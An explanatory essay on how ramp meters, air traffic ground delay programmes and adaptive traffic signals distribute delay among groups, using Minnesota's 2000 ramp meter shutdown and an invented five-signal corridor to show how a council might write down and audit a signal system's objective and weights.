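By 2000 the Minnesota Department of Transportation (MnDOT) had about 430 ramp meters on 210 miles of motorway around Minneapolis and St Paul. Some drivers waited more than 20 minutes, according to *Metering Motoring* (streets.mn, 2014) by David Levinson, who studied the meters at the University of Minnesota. MnDOT's engineers were sure that metering reduced total delay, and they did not consider ramp delay an important measure. Their chief told a newspaper that drivers with long waits and no faster route should consider changing jobs or moving house.

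State senator Dick Day campaigned to turn the meters off. An early bill in the Minnesota Legislature, *SF 14*, would have set them all to flashing yellow for a study. MnDOT instead commissioned three university studies that left the meters running, but in 2000 the legislature insisted on a shutdown.

Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001) is the official report on the test, which cost $651,600. The consultancy collected data with the meters on for five weeks from 11 September. MnDOT switched every meter to flashing yellow from 16 October to 8 December. The consultancy skipped the first week to let drivers adjust, then collected data for another five weeks. It measured traffic on four corridors and surveyed 1,500 travellers, half before the shutdown and half during it. The advisory committee included four state legislators, a drivers' association and the bus operator.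 Levinson writes that the study team kept out many of MnDOT's metering engineers and the university researchers it had funded.

| Average across the test corridors, peak periods | Meters on | Meters off |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles on the motorway | 14,442 | 13,168 |
| Speed (mph) | 53.5 | 46.1 |
| Travel time over about nine miles (minutes) | 10.8 | 13.2 |
| Standard deviation of travel time (minutes) | 2.1 | 4.0 |
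| Time spent on the ramp (minutes) | 2.6 | 0.3 |

Traffic volume fell by 9% and travel time rose by 22%. The parallel main roads in the study carried no more traffic than before, so the missing drivers had probably changed their travel times, used other local streets or stayed at home.

Crashes on metered motorways rose from 261 to 476 in the peak periods, but crashes normally increase in late autumn. In the two previous years they had risen by 44.5% between the same dates, and the same rise would have meant 377 in 2000. The actual number was 26% higher. If crashes are independent events, the true increase could be anywhere between about 4% and 53%, allowing for chance. Metering probably does prevent crashes, but eight weeks were too short to show precisely how many. Darker evenings and worse weather may also explain part of the slowdown.

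### The delay mostly moved

With the meters on, drivers on an average corridor saved 590 vehicle-hours per peak period on the motorway and lost 516 on the ramps, but the results differed widely between corridors. The last column of the table below is Cambridge Systematics' changes in travel time multiplied by the number of vehicles on the motorway and on the ramps.

| Corridor and peak | Saved per vehicle on the motorway (minutes) | Added per vehicle on the ramps (minutes) | Net saving from metering (vehicle-hours) |
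|---|---|---|---|
| I-494 northbound, afternoon | 1.3 | 3.7 | −170 |
| I-494 southbound, morning | 4.9 | 2.8 | 540 |
| I-35W northbound, morning | 0.8 | 3.1 | −240 |
| I-94 eastbound, afternoon | 2.6 | 1.3 | 300 |
| I-94 westbound, morning | 3.0 | 1.3 | 340 |
| I-94 westbound, afternoon | 3.0 | 2.8 | −320 |
| I-35E northbound, afternoon | 0.5 | 1.2 | −40 |
| I-35E southbound, morning | 3.6 | 2.2 | 600 |

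In four of the eight cases, metering added more travel time than it saved. These figures cover only the measured stretches, and many drivers travelled further, so they had more to gain. Even so, Cambridge Systematics estimated that metering across the whole region saved only 25,121 hours a year, worth about $250,000. The engineers were right that total delay was lower with the meters on, but the difference was small.

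The case for metering rested mainly on benefits other than the saving in average travel time. More predictable journeys were worth $25 million a year and fewer crashes $18 million, partly offset by higher fuel use, for a net annual benefit of $40 million. The value of predictability is uncertain. In the official figures, it is worth about 100 times as much as the saving in average travel time. Zhang and Levinson (2001), in *Travel Time Variability After A Shock*, put it at 37% of the travel time saving on the motorways they studied in the afternoon peak. The two studies covered different roads and hours, and the official ratio is high partly because the saving in average travel time was small.

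### Who gained and who waited

A driver waits at the meter once but saves time on every mile of faster motorway. On the official averages, the meter added 2.3 minutes and the motorway saved 2.45 minutes over nine miles, so a driver had to travel about 8.5 miles to break even. *Evaluating Effectiveness of Ramp Meters* (Levinson and Zhang, 2004) found the same pattern on Trunk Highway 169, where metering made trips of more than three exits faster and shorter trips slower.

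How much people gained from the meters also depended on where they lived. Only 54% of peak travellers in the test corridors routinely encountered a working meter. The others included people who joined the motorway beyond the metered area, who got a faster road without the wait. During the shutdown, people with the longest trips and those who started furthest from the city were the most likely to say that traffic had got worse. Day represented a town outside the metered area, so many of Day's constituents may have benefited from the meters on their way into the city.

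Zhang and Levinson, in *Estimation of Demand Response to Ramp Metering*, used traffic counts from the shutdown to show that meters led people to put off short non-work trips until the meters were off. Ramp-delay figures leave these people out because they didn't wait at the meters, just as a pedestrian count leaves out anyone whom long waits have discouraged from walking.

Levinson, Zhang and Sheikh (2004) found in *Measuring the Equity and Efficiency of Ramp Meters* that the most efficient form of ramp control was also the least equitable. To see how this can happen, suppose a bottleneck can take 100 fewer vehicles than are heading for it. Everyone who enters at the last ramp before the bottleneck will reach it, so holding 100 vehicles there is enough. At a ramp further out, half the drivers may leave the motorway before the bottleneck, so the meter would have to hold 200. A system that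 minimises total delay therefore makes the drivers at the last ramp do all the waiting.

Zhang and Levinson's remedy, in *Balancing Efficiency and Equity of Ramp Meters* (2005), was to weight travel time before adding it up. They showed that, under certain assumptions, this is the same as giving ramp delay a weight that changes with its length. A weight that rises with the wait protects the few drivers who wait longest, as the "unhappiness" measure does for pedestrians. Zhang and Levinson demonstrated their method only in a traffic simulator.

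### The four-minute limit

During the shutdown, support for changing how the meters worked rose from about 60% to 70% among travellers surveyed in the test corridors. Support for a permanent shutdown stayed at about 20%, while support for returning to the old settings fell from about 20% to 10%. Cambridge Systematics called metering a good use of public money but recommended a new policy that balanced efficiency with what the public would accept.

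MnDOT turned the meters back on in December 2000 with faster green lights and shorter operating hours. It planned to permanently shut off 60 of the 273 morning meters and 63 of the 329 evening ones, according to the Minnesota Daily's *Improving traffic*. In 2002 it introduced a system that automatically monitors waits and limits them to four minutes on local ramps and two minutes on ramps between motorways, according to MnDOT's *Twin Cities Metro Area Ramp Meter Study*.

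At the meter in the earlier example, a four-minute limit allows a queue of 40 vehicles. Once the queue is that long, the meter has to admit vehicles as fast as they arrive, however crowded the motorway is. MnDOT's *Ramp meters* tells drivers that this is why a meter may run quickly while the motorway is stop-and-go. MnDOT leaves some ramps unmetered because they are too busy to meter within the limit.

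The limit therefore does the most harm when the motorway is fullest. *A Dynamic-Zone-Based Coordinated Ramp-Metering Algorithm* (Geroliminis, Srivastava and Michalopoulos, 2011) presents a control method designed partly to help traffic recover after metering has been disabled because waits exceeded the maximum. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002) gives an early estimate of how much the gentler approach slowed the motorway. It reports that motorway travel times on the four test corridors rose by 5% to 10% between 2000 and 2001, less than half the increase during the shutdown. The estimate predates the 2002 system, and growth in traffic may explain some of the increase.

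Support for a complete shutdown fell from 21% to about 14% over the same period. A 2005 bill in the Minnesota Legislature, *HF 1573*, would still have required MnDOT to deactivate 100 meters. The region now has 433, about as many as before the test.

### How a ground delay programme assigns landing slots

When fog or storms reduce the number of aircraft that can land at an American airport, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can start a ground delay programme. Aircraft wait at their departure airports, which is safer and uses less fuel than circling near their destination. The FAA divides the available time into landing slots, gives one to each flight, and subtracts the flying time to set a new departure time.

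Under the standard rule, ration by schedule, flights receive landing slots in the order they were originally due to land. Suppose an airport expects one landing a minute and fog cuts this to one every two minutes. The flight due at minute 10 gets the slot at minute 20 and is 10 minutes late, and the flight due at minute 60 is an hour late.

In this simple case, no other order would reduce total flight delay, because the total is the sum of the slot times minus the sum of the scheduled times, as long as no slot goes unused. Other rules can do better when the goal is broader or the problem more complicated.

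One reason is that aircraft carry different numbers of people. If a 50-passenger flight is due at minute 30 and a 250-passenger flight at minute 31, ration by schedule delays them by 30 and 31 minutes. Swapping their landing slots saves 400 passenger-minutes without changing total flight delay. Ration by schedule gives a small aircraft the same weight as a large one, just as vehicle delay gives a car the same weight as a full bus.

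Uncertain weather is another reason to hold shorter flights. Suppose a five-hour flight and a one-hour flight are both due at 5 pm, and one of them must wait for a 7 pm slot. If the one-hour flight is held and the fog lifts at 4 pm, it can leave at once and arrive on time. If the five-hour flight had been held instead, it would have taken off at 2 pm and could not make up the two hours. Always holding the shorter flight lowers the expected delay but puts more of it on short trips, as ramp meters do. The FAA applies this idea in part by exempting some long-distance flights.

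### Why airlines accepted ration by schedule

Before the FAA adopted ration by schedule in the late 1990s, it assigned landing slots using airlines' latest estimates of when their flights would arrive. An airline that reported a mechanical problem could therefore get a later slot on top of its existing delay, and one that cancelled a flight could lose the slot. This gave airlines a reason to withhold such information, so landing slots went unused.

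Ration by schedule removed that penalty by basing an airline's claim to a slot on the published timetable. An airline that cancels a flight can give the slot to another of its own flights. If none of them can use it, the FAA moves other airlines' flights forward to fill it and gives the first airline a later slot that this frees. Reporting a cancellation now helps the airline as well as everyone else. A rule that airlines considered fair also reduced waste. The usual calculation of the price of fairness leaves out this benefit because it treats the available information as fixed.

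### What fairness costs across a network

Ration by schedule is harder to apply when a flight passes through several congested places. Suppose flight A needs two congested sections of airspace, while B needs only the first and C only the second. If A goes first, B and C each wait 10 minutes, and total delay is 20 minutes. If A waits 10 minutes, B and C are both on time, and total delay is 10 minutes. A system that minimises total delay will hold A, and will hold it again if two more flights like B and C appear. A pedestrian phase that stops two streams of traffic is at the same disadvantage.

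*The European Air Traffic Flow Management Problem* found that fundamental conflicts between efficiency and equity may often arise in Europe, where both airspace and airport limits matter. It also found that having an aircraft wait in the air sometimes reduces total delay, even though waiting on the ground is cheaper.

*Fairness and Collaboration in Network Air Traffic Flow Management* (Bertsimas and Gupta, 2016) extends the principle of schedule order to a whole network. Its model adds a penalty to the cost of delay for each reversal, a pair of flights that arrive in the opposite order to the timetable. Holding flight A saves 10 minutes but creates two reversals, so a penalty above 5 minutes per reversal would let A go first. Tests on six days of American flight data showed a trade-off between fairness and efficiency. Choosing the penalty means deciding how much extra delay is acceptable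 to keep the original order, much like choosing the weight on pedestrian waiting.

### Measurement, organisation and switching off

| | Pedestrians at signals | Drivers at ramp meters | Airlines in ground delay programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the operator measure their delay? | Seldom; often only a button press | Automatically since 2002 | Yes, for every flight |
| Can they object effectively? | In some cities, through campaign groups | Yes, through voters and a senator | Yes, through regular contact with the FAA |
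| Can the operator switch the system off for a test? | Yes, the adaptive part | Yes | Not usefully, because the airport would still lack capacity |

MnDOT could have recorded ramp queues at any time in the 1990s, but it had little reason to while its engineers thought ramp delay unimportant. Political pressure led to both the test and the permanent monitoring. Seattle's pedestrians also won changes by complaining, but SDOT still did not measure their delay a year later.

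The shutdown was valuable because it tested both sides' claims. The engineers had predicted a catastrophe that did not happen, and motorists who blamed the meters for their delays found that traffic generally got worse without them. Cities have run similar on-off tests of adaptive signals, but they mostly recorded vehicles, so the tests can't show how the signals affected people whose delay wasn't measured.

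The comparison with airlines is the weakest. A few large companies use the same airports every day, know exactly how late each flight was, can exchange slots, and can accept a loss one day in expectation of a gain the next. Pedestrians are numerous, mostly unrecorded and unable to trade places with a driver. Air passengers are more like pedestrians, since nobody asks them which flight should wait, and an airline may care more about its aircraft and crews than about passengers' missed connections.

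Ramp meters also differ from crossings in who benefits. A driver who waits at a meter then uses the faster motorway, so the time saved there can make up for the wait. A pedestrian who waits longer so that traffic can keep moving gets no benefit from the wait on that walk.

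## Specifying and auditing an objective

Any driver can check Minnesota's four-minute limit on ramp waits with a watch. Seattle has published maximum cycle lengths, but signal systems seldom come with a full statement of whose waiting counts and how much. A city could write such a statement before it buys or changes the software, then check the system's records against it.

Agencies often choose a signal system before they know what they need it to do. In its 2019 model documents for buying signal systems, the Federal Highway Administration describes agencies that choose a product from short demonstrations and advertising, and learn what they need only during acceptance testing, when they usually have to give up some functions and pay more for others. Mirjalili (2026), in *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you*, discusses an AI-controlled signal that the City of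 Moreton Bay in Queensland planned to test later that year, and argues that cities should decide their public goals before they turn to the technology.

### One corridor on one page

Suppose a council runs five signals on an invented street, Mill Road. In a typical daytime hour, the junctions together handle 6,000 cars and vans carrying 7,200 people, 60 buses carrying 1,800, 300 cyclists and 3,000 pedestrians. Anyone who passes through several junctions counts once at each. The council's statement of the signals' objective could fit on a page.

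| Item | Statement for Mill Road |
|---|---|
| Who counts | Everyone who passes through a junction, on any street and by any means of travel |
| Sensors | Loops for vehicles and bicycles; passenger counters on buses; cameras that count people at the two busiest crossings; elsewhere, button presses corrected by a yearly count |
| Unit | Seconds of delay per person, assuming 1.2 people per car or van |
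| Weights | 1.5 for people on foot; 1 for everyone else |
| Limits | Cycles of at most 90 seconds; at least 10 seconds of Walk in every cycle from 7 am to 7 pm; at other times, Walk within 45 seconds of a button press |
| Failures | If a sensor or the software fails, a stored plan that meets the same limits |
| Approval | The elected transport committee, after public consultation; expires after four years |
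| Review | If any group's average delay rises by more than 5 seconds, if a daytime wait on foot exceeds 80 seconds, or if the supplier changes the optimising software |

The weight of 1.5 is the lower of the two figures that Wardman and colleagues' review supports for walking and waiting. Another council might choose 1 or 2. Once a council writes down its weight and the reason for it, residents can dispute both and an auditor can test whether the signals apply that weight.

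The night-time limit protects someone crossing alone. Engineers can adjust the signals for roadworks or a football match without a vote, as long as they stay within the limits, but only the committee can change the weights and limits.

The council should also record how accurate each count is. Levinson's estimates from button presses were wrong by roughly a quarter at a typical crossing, so a 5% change in estimated waiting at a single crossing would mean little.

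### A harmful change that passes the usual test

Now suppose the supplier offers an update that shortens the Walk across Mill Road's side streets from 30 seconds to 10, as Seattle had done on Mercer Street. Turning drivers have to give way to pedestrians for less time, so traffic moves better. The cycle stays at 90 seconds and Walk still appears every time, so the update breaks none of the limits.

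| Group | People per hour | Average delay before (seconds) | Average delay after (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In cars and vans | 7,200 | 25 | 23 |
| On buses | 1,800 | 25 | 23 |
| Cycling | 300 | 25 | 25 |
| Crossing side streets on foot | 2,000 | 20 | 36 |
| Crossing Mill Road on foot | 1,000 | 36 | 36 |

If the system's own measure is vehicle delay, its report will show an 8% improvement. An audit that uses only this measure will pass the update, and so will one that counts people but only those in vehicles, as Christofa's objective does.

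An audit that covers everyone gives the opposite result. People in vehicles save 18,000 seconds an hour in total, and pedestrians lose 32,000. With the council's weight of 1.5, the pedestrians' loss counts as 48,000. A driver who travels the length of the street saves 10 seconds, while someone who walks it and crosses all five side streets waits 80 seconds longer on average. The rise of 16 seconds per crossing also triggers a review under the council's statement, even though the signals still meet every limit.

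The audit has to measure delay for the groups that the objective leaves out. If the software reduces the delay it counts by shifting it onto people it doesn't count, its own score will improve.

### What averages and totals leave out

A fault at one quiet crossing can have little effect on the average wait for all pedestrians. Suppose Walk appears only in every second cycle at a crossing that 20 people use each hour. They wait 80 seconds on average and up to 170, but the average for all 3,000 pedestrians rises by only 0.3 seconds. An audit should therefore list how many waits exceeded the limit at each crossing in each hour. It should also give the wait that one person in 20 exceeds, because the single longest wait in a log may come from a sticking button.

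Total waiting time can also fall because fewer people cross. If longer waits discouraged a fifth of the people who cross the side streets, their total waiting after the update would fall from 72,000 seconds an hour to 57,600. The audit needs to report the number of people alongside the total, and count those who cross on red separately.

It is also safer to report changes in seconds than in percentages. Gettman and colleagues warn that percentages exaggerate changes in small numbers. For example, a rise from 2 seconds to 3 is a 50% increase, but nobody would notice it. They suggest that percentages may be the biggest reason for confusion about how well adaptive signals work.

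### Why an outside body needs the raw records

The operator chose the settings and the supplier wants to sell the next version, so both have an interest in a favourable audit. The federal model documents still suggest that consultants or the supplier's staff could periodically audit a system's setup and performance. This may be a sensible way to find faults, but it is a weak check on whether the objective is right.

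An outside auditor who receives only summaries is limited by the operator's choices about what to measure. For example, a report of average delay per button press leaves out crossings on pedestrian recall and people who arrive after the button has been pressed. To correct for such gaps, the auditor needs the original log of greens, Walks, button presses and detector readings, and a dated history of the settings and software versions.

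Agencies can already buy suitable equipment. The Federal Highway Administration offers them an optional requirement for a performance server, independent of the signal system, that handles a detailed log of controller events. A separate organisation can run this server. The Administration's older guidance also recommends using logged data to investigate complaints, such as a driver's report of waiting 30 minutes for a green light. An agency could use the same log to settle a pedestrian's complaint about a missing Walk signal.

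### Working out the weights from behaviour

An auditor can also estimate what weight a system gives pedestrians, even if nobody will say or nobody knows. For any change that would speed up vehicles and delay people on foot, the auditor calculates the break-even weight,

r = seconds saved by people in vehicles / seconds lost by people on foot

A system that minimises weighted delay makes the change only if r is greater than its weight on pedestrian waiting. For the Mill Road update, r is 18,000 / 32,000, or 0.56. If the council accepts the update, it is acting as if a second of a pedestrian's waiting were worth at most 0.56 seconds of anyone else's, whatever it wrote in its statement.

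Several decisions together narrow the weight to a range. Suppose the records show that the software rejected changes with ratios of 0.2 and 0.4, and made changes with ratios of 0.6, 0.9 and 2.1, which fits a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. If it had also rejected a change with a ratio of 1.5, no single weight could explain all six decisions, and the auditor would look for a limit, a faulty sensor or a different weight at that junction.

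The estimate depends on what would have happened under the option the system rejected, which usually has to be simulated. If some people on Mill Road crossed on red and this reduced the pedestrians' loss by a quarter, r would rise to 0.75, still only half the approved weight.

A low implied weight can come from poor sensing. If 12 people are waiting but the software registers only a button press, a weight of 1.5 works out at 0.125 per person. The remedy is then a better count or a longer Walk rather than a higher weight.

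A simpler test is to compare hours with similar vehicle traffic but different numbers of pedestrians, such as an hour on a school day and one on a holiday. If the green times stay the same, the software gives the extra pedestrians no weight. Engineers may still have allowed for them when setting the limits, so the auditor should check those too.

### What American buyers have to write down

In the United States, federal rules already require some of this paperwork. Any intelligent transport systems project that uses Highway Trust Fund money needs a systems engineering analysis in proportion to its size. The Federal Highway Administration's *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Adaptive Signal Control Technology (ASCT) Systems*, published in 2012, gives agencies a template. According to the document, agencies had switched off many adaptive systems early over the previous two decades, mostly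 because they lacked resources or skills, but sometimes because the system's objectives did not match the agency's.

Agencies choose among objectives that include smooth flow, maximum throughput, managed queues and fair access to properties along the road. A Federal Highway Administration list of sample statements includes a goal of sharing green time fairly between vehicles and pedestrians, and requirements for a maximum cycle length and a maximum time between greens for any phase with demand. An agency could therefore write much of the Mill Road statement using standard wording.

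The Federal Highway Administration lets agencies choose to "disregard pedestrians" when the software calculates signal timings, and have the local controller serve pedestrians when they appear. It recommends this only where pedestrians are rare, but leaves each agency to decide what counts as rare.

The template separates verification, which checks whether the system meets its written requirements, from validation, which checks whether it achieves the agency's objectives. The Mill Road update would pass verification because it breaks no limit, and it would pass validation if the council had chosen only smooth flow from the menu of objectives. Neither step can detect harm to a group that the agency left out when it set the requirements and objectives.

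The Federal Highway Administration's *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Central Traffic Signal Systems* replaced the 2012 edition in 2019. Between 2010 and 2019, American agencies installed more than 100 adaptive systems, many of them using this systems engineering process. Benekohal and colleagues report that Illinois used it to specify an adaptive system for a field test. The new edition generally limits "stakeholders" to people with a role in using the signal management system, but makes an exception for adaptive control. Its list of people and systems involved includes the travelling public, whose role it describes as looking at the signals.

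Gettman and colleagues reviewed evaluations in 2013 and found that most agencies and evaluators had stated no specific objectives or performance targets. The template may have improved this since, but a count of installed systems cannot show which objectives the buyers chose.

### What the public can see

New South Wales has a clearer order of priority. In January 2021 Transport for NSW released a two-page policy on allocating road space. Better Streets' *How is the road user space allocation policy being implemented in NSW?* reports that the policy aims to reduce the share of trips by private car and requires planners to consider people walking first. Staff also have to document the trade-offs they make. Bicycle NSW's *Roads Act Review submission* (2025) asked the state to write the policy into law, so at that time it was still agency policy rather than law.

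The same agency does not publish its signal timings, and its raw controller records remain restricted. A resident may therefore be able to find out why a street lost a traffic lane but not how long pedestrians wait at its signals. Without such records, it is hard to check what effect a documented trade-off had.

Some governments list the algorithms they use in public registers, and the Dutch national register includes entries for traffic signals. An entry typically describes the software's purpose, its data and the role of staff. Residents can learn from it that software sets the timings and whom to ask about it, but the entry need not include a maximum cycle length or a weight. Linking to a page like Mill Road's would take little work and make the register much more useful.

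### When the EU AI Act applies

The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. As passed in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

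An AI that checks whether somebody is still on the crossing before the signal releases traffic would probably qualify as a safety component. Software that only shares out green time is a harder case. If a separate controller enforces minimum crossing times and prevents conflicting greens, a failure of the optimiser causes delay rather than danger, so the supplier could argue that the optimiser is not a safety component. Older rule-based systems may fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people.

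The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Even then, the duties will mainly cover risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Waiting sixteen extra seconds at a kerb would not normally count as such a risk. Delay could become relevant if it led people to cross on red, or if the timings prevented disabled people from crossing at all.

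The 2024 text also exempts this category from several provisions that would help people outside the operator. Public bodies do not have to assess how such systems affect fundamental rights, providers register them nationally instead of in the EU-wide database, and the Act gives affected people no right to an explanation of individual decisions. A European city that wants to control how its signals distribute delay will therefore have to set its own rules.

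### Power, water, computing and road space

Most of the procedure carries over to AI that allocates other shared resources, and the choice of unit matters just as much. Suppose an electricity company has to cut demand by 2 megawatts for an hour. It can disconnect 2,000 flats that use 1 kilowatt each or 667 larger homes that use 3. A system that minimises undelivered energy would treat these choices as equal, although the first leaves three times as many households without power. Counting households instead would still not protect somebody who depends on a medical device at home, so the system also needs a limit.

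The same problem with sensors arises in a water network, where a pressure gauge at the pumping station cannot show that top-floor taps have run dry. Software that assigns a traffic lane by counting the cyclists already using the road will miss those who avoid it because it feels unsafe.

Delay is easier to measure in computing than in traffic because a data centre records who submitted each job and when it finished. But a system that minimises average completion time tends to run short jobs first, so a long job can wait indefinitely unless waiting time is capped. Users can also learn to split a long job into short ones, so an auditor has to check whether people have changed their behaviour to suit the measure.

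An objective is harder to audit when the system has learned it. Suppose a company trains a signal controller on ten years of decisions by engineers who had no pedestrian counts. The controller will probably learn to ignore crowds, although nobody chose to give them zero weight. Because the weight isn't written in the code, the auditor has to infer it from the controller's behaviour, which several objectives might explain equally well. If crowds gather only when traffic is light, prompt Walk signals could mean that the controller gives weight to pedestrians or that there were no cars to serve. The auditor would need to test the controller with a large crowd in heavy traffic to find out.

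Retraining can change the implied weight without any change to the written statement. The operator should run every new version through the same fixed set of test situations before it goes live. The auditor also needs records of ordinary operation, since good behaviour in a test may not continue outside it. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

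Auditors cannot turn some systems off to measure their effects. Minnesota could shut down its ramp meters for eight weeks, but no city would turn off its power grid to see what the control software contributes. Gettman and colleagues note that on-off tests are politically difficult even for adaptive signals, because people outside the field often think it unwise to disable a technology on purpose. Auditors can instead switch between two approved settings on randomly chosen days, or run the new software alongside the old without giving it control and compare their decisions. Neither method shows how people would manage without the system, but both can show which groups gain or lose from a particular setting.

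### Cost, privacy and politics

Even small towns may be able to afford this. Writing the statement is fairly quick. The Federal Highway Administration estimated that an experienced signal operator could make a first pass through its 2012 sample statements and requirements in one or two days. Gathering complete data takes longer, but a town with five junctions and no detailed records could send someone with a stopwatch to each junction for eight hours a year, or 40 hours in total. That would be enough to detect a rise of 16 seconds, but it would miss rare faults.

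Privacy is a stronger objection, because cameras installed to count pedestrians could later be used to identify them. The council can require the cameras to count people on the device and delete the images at once, and ban any other use. It may not need cameras at all, since automatic Walk signals and a maximum cycle length protect pedestrians without detecting anyone. Logs of button presses contain no names, but at a very quiet crossing they could reveal one person's routine. The council should therefore publish hourly figures and give the full log only to the auditor.

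The risk of hacking, which road authorities may also raise, is a weak reason to withhold records of how long each red light lasted, because anyone standing at the junction could have timed it. Mirjalili describes American researchers who attacked signals at real junctions and showed that an intruder could freeze the lights or change their timing. Their findings are a good reason to protect passwords and network details.

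Written weights can go out of date, as New Zealand's official values did within a decade. The four-year expiry date on Mill Road means the committee must reconsider the weights, and the existing limits should stay in force until it does. The council could also approve different weights for different hours, since the federal template already allows objectives to vary by time of day.

A well-organised neighbourhood might also lobby successfully for a higher weight for its own crossings, or officials might choose whichever weight justifies a decision they have already made. A council can make this harder by setting one weight for the whole city, requiring a published reason for each exception, and approving the weight before anyone calculates its effect on a particular scheme. Publishing each scheme's break-even weight would also show how much the decision depends on the weight chosen. A majority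 could still vote to give pedestrians little weight, but it would have to do so openly, and the voters who wait at the crossings would know who was responsible.
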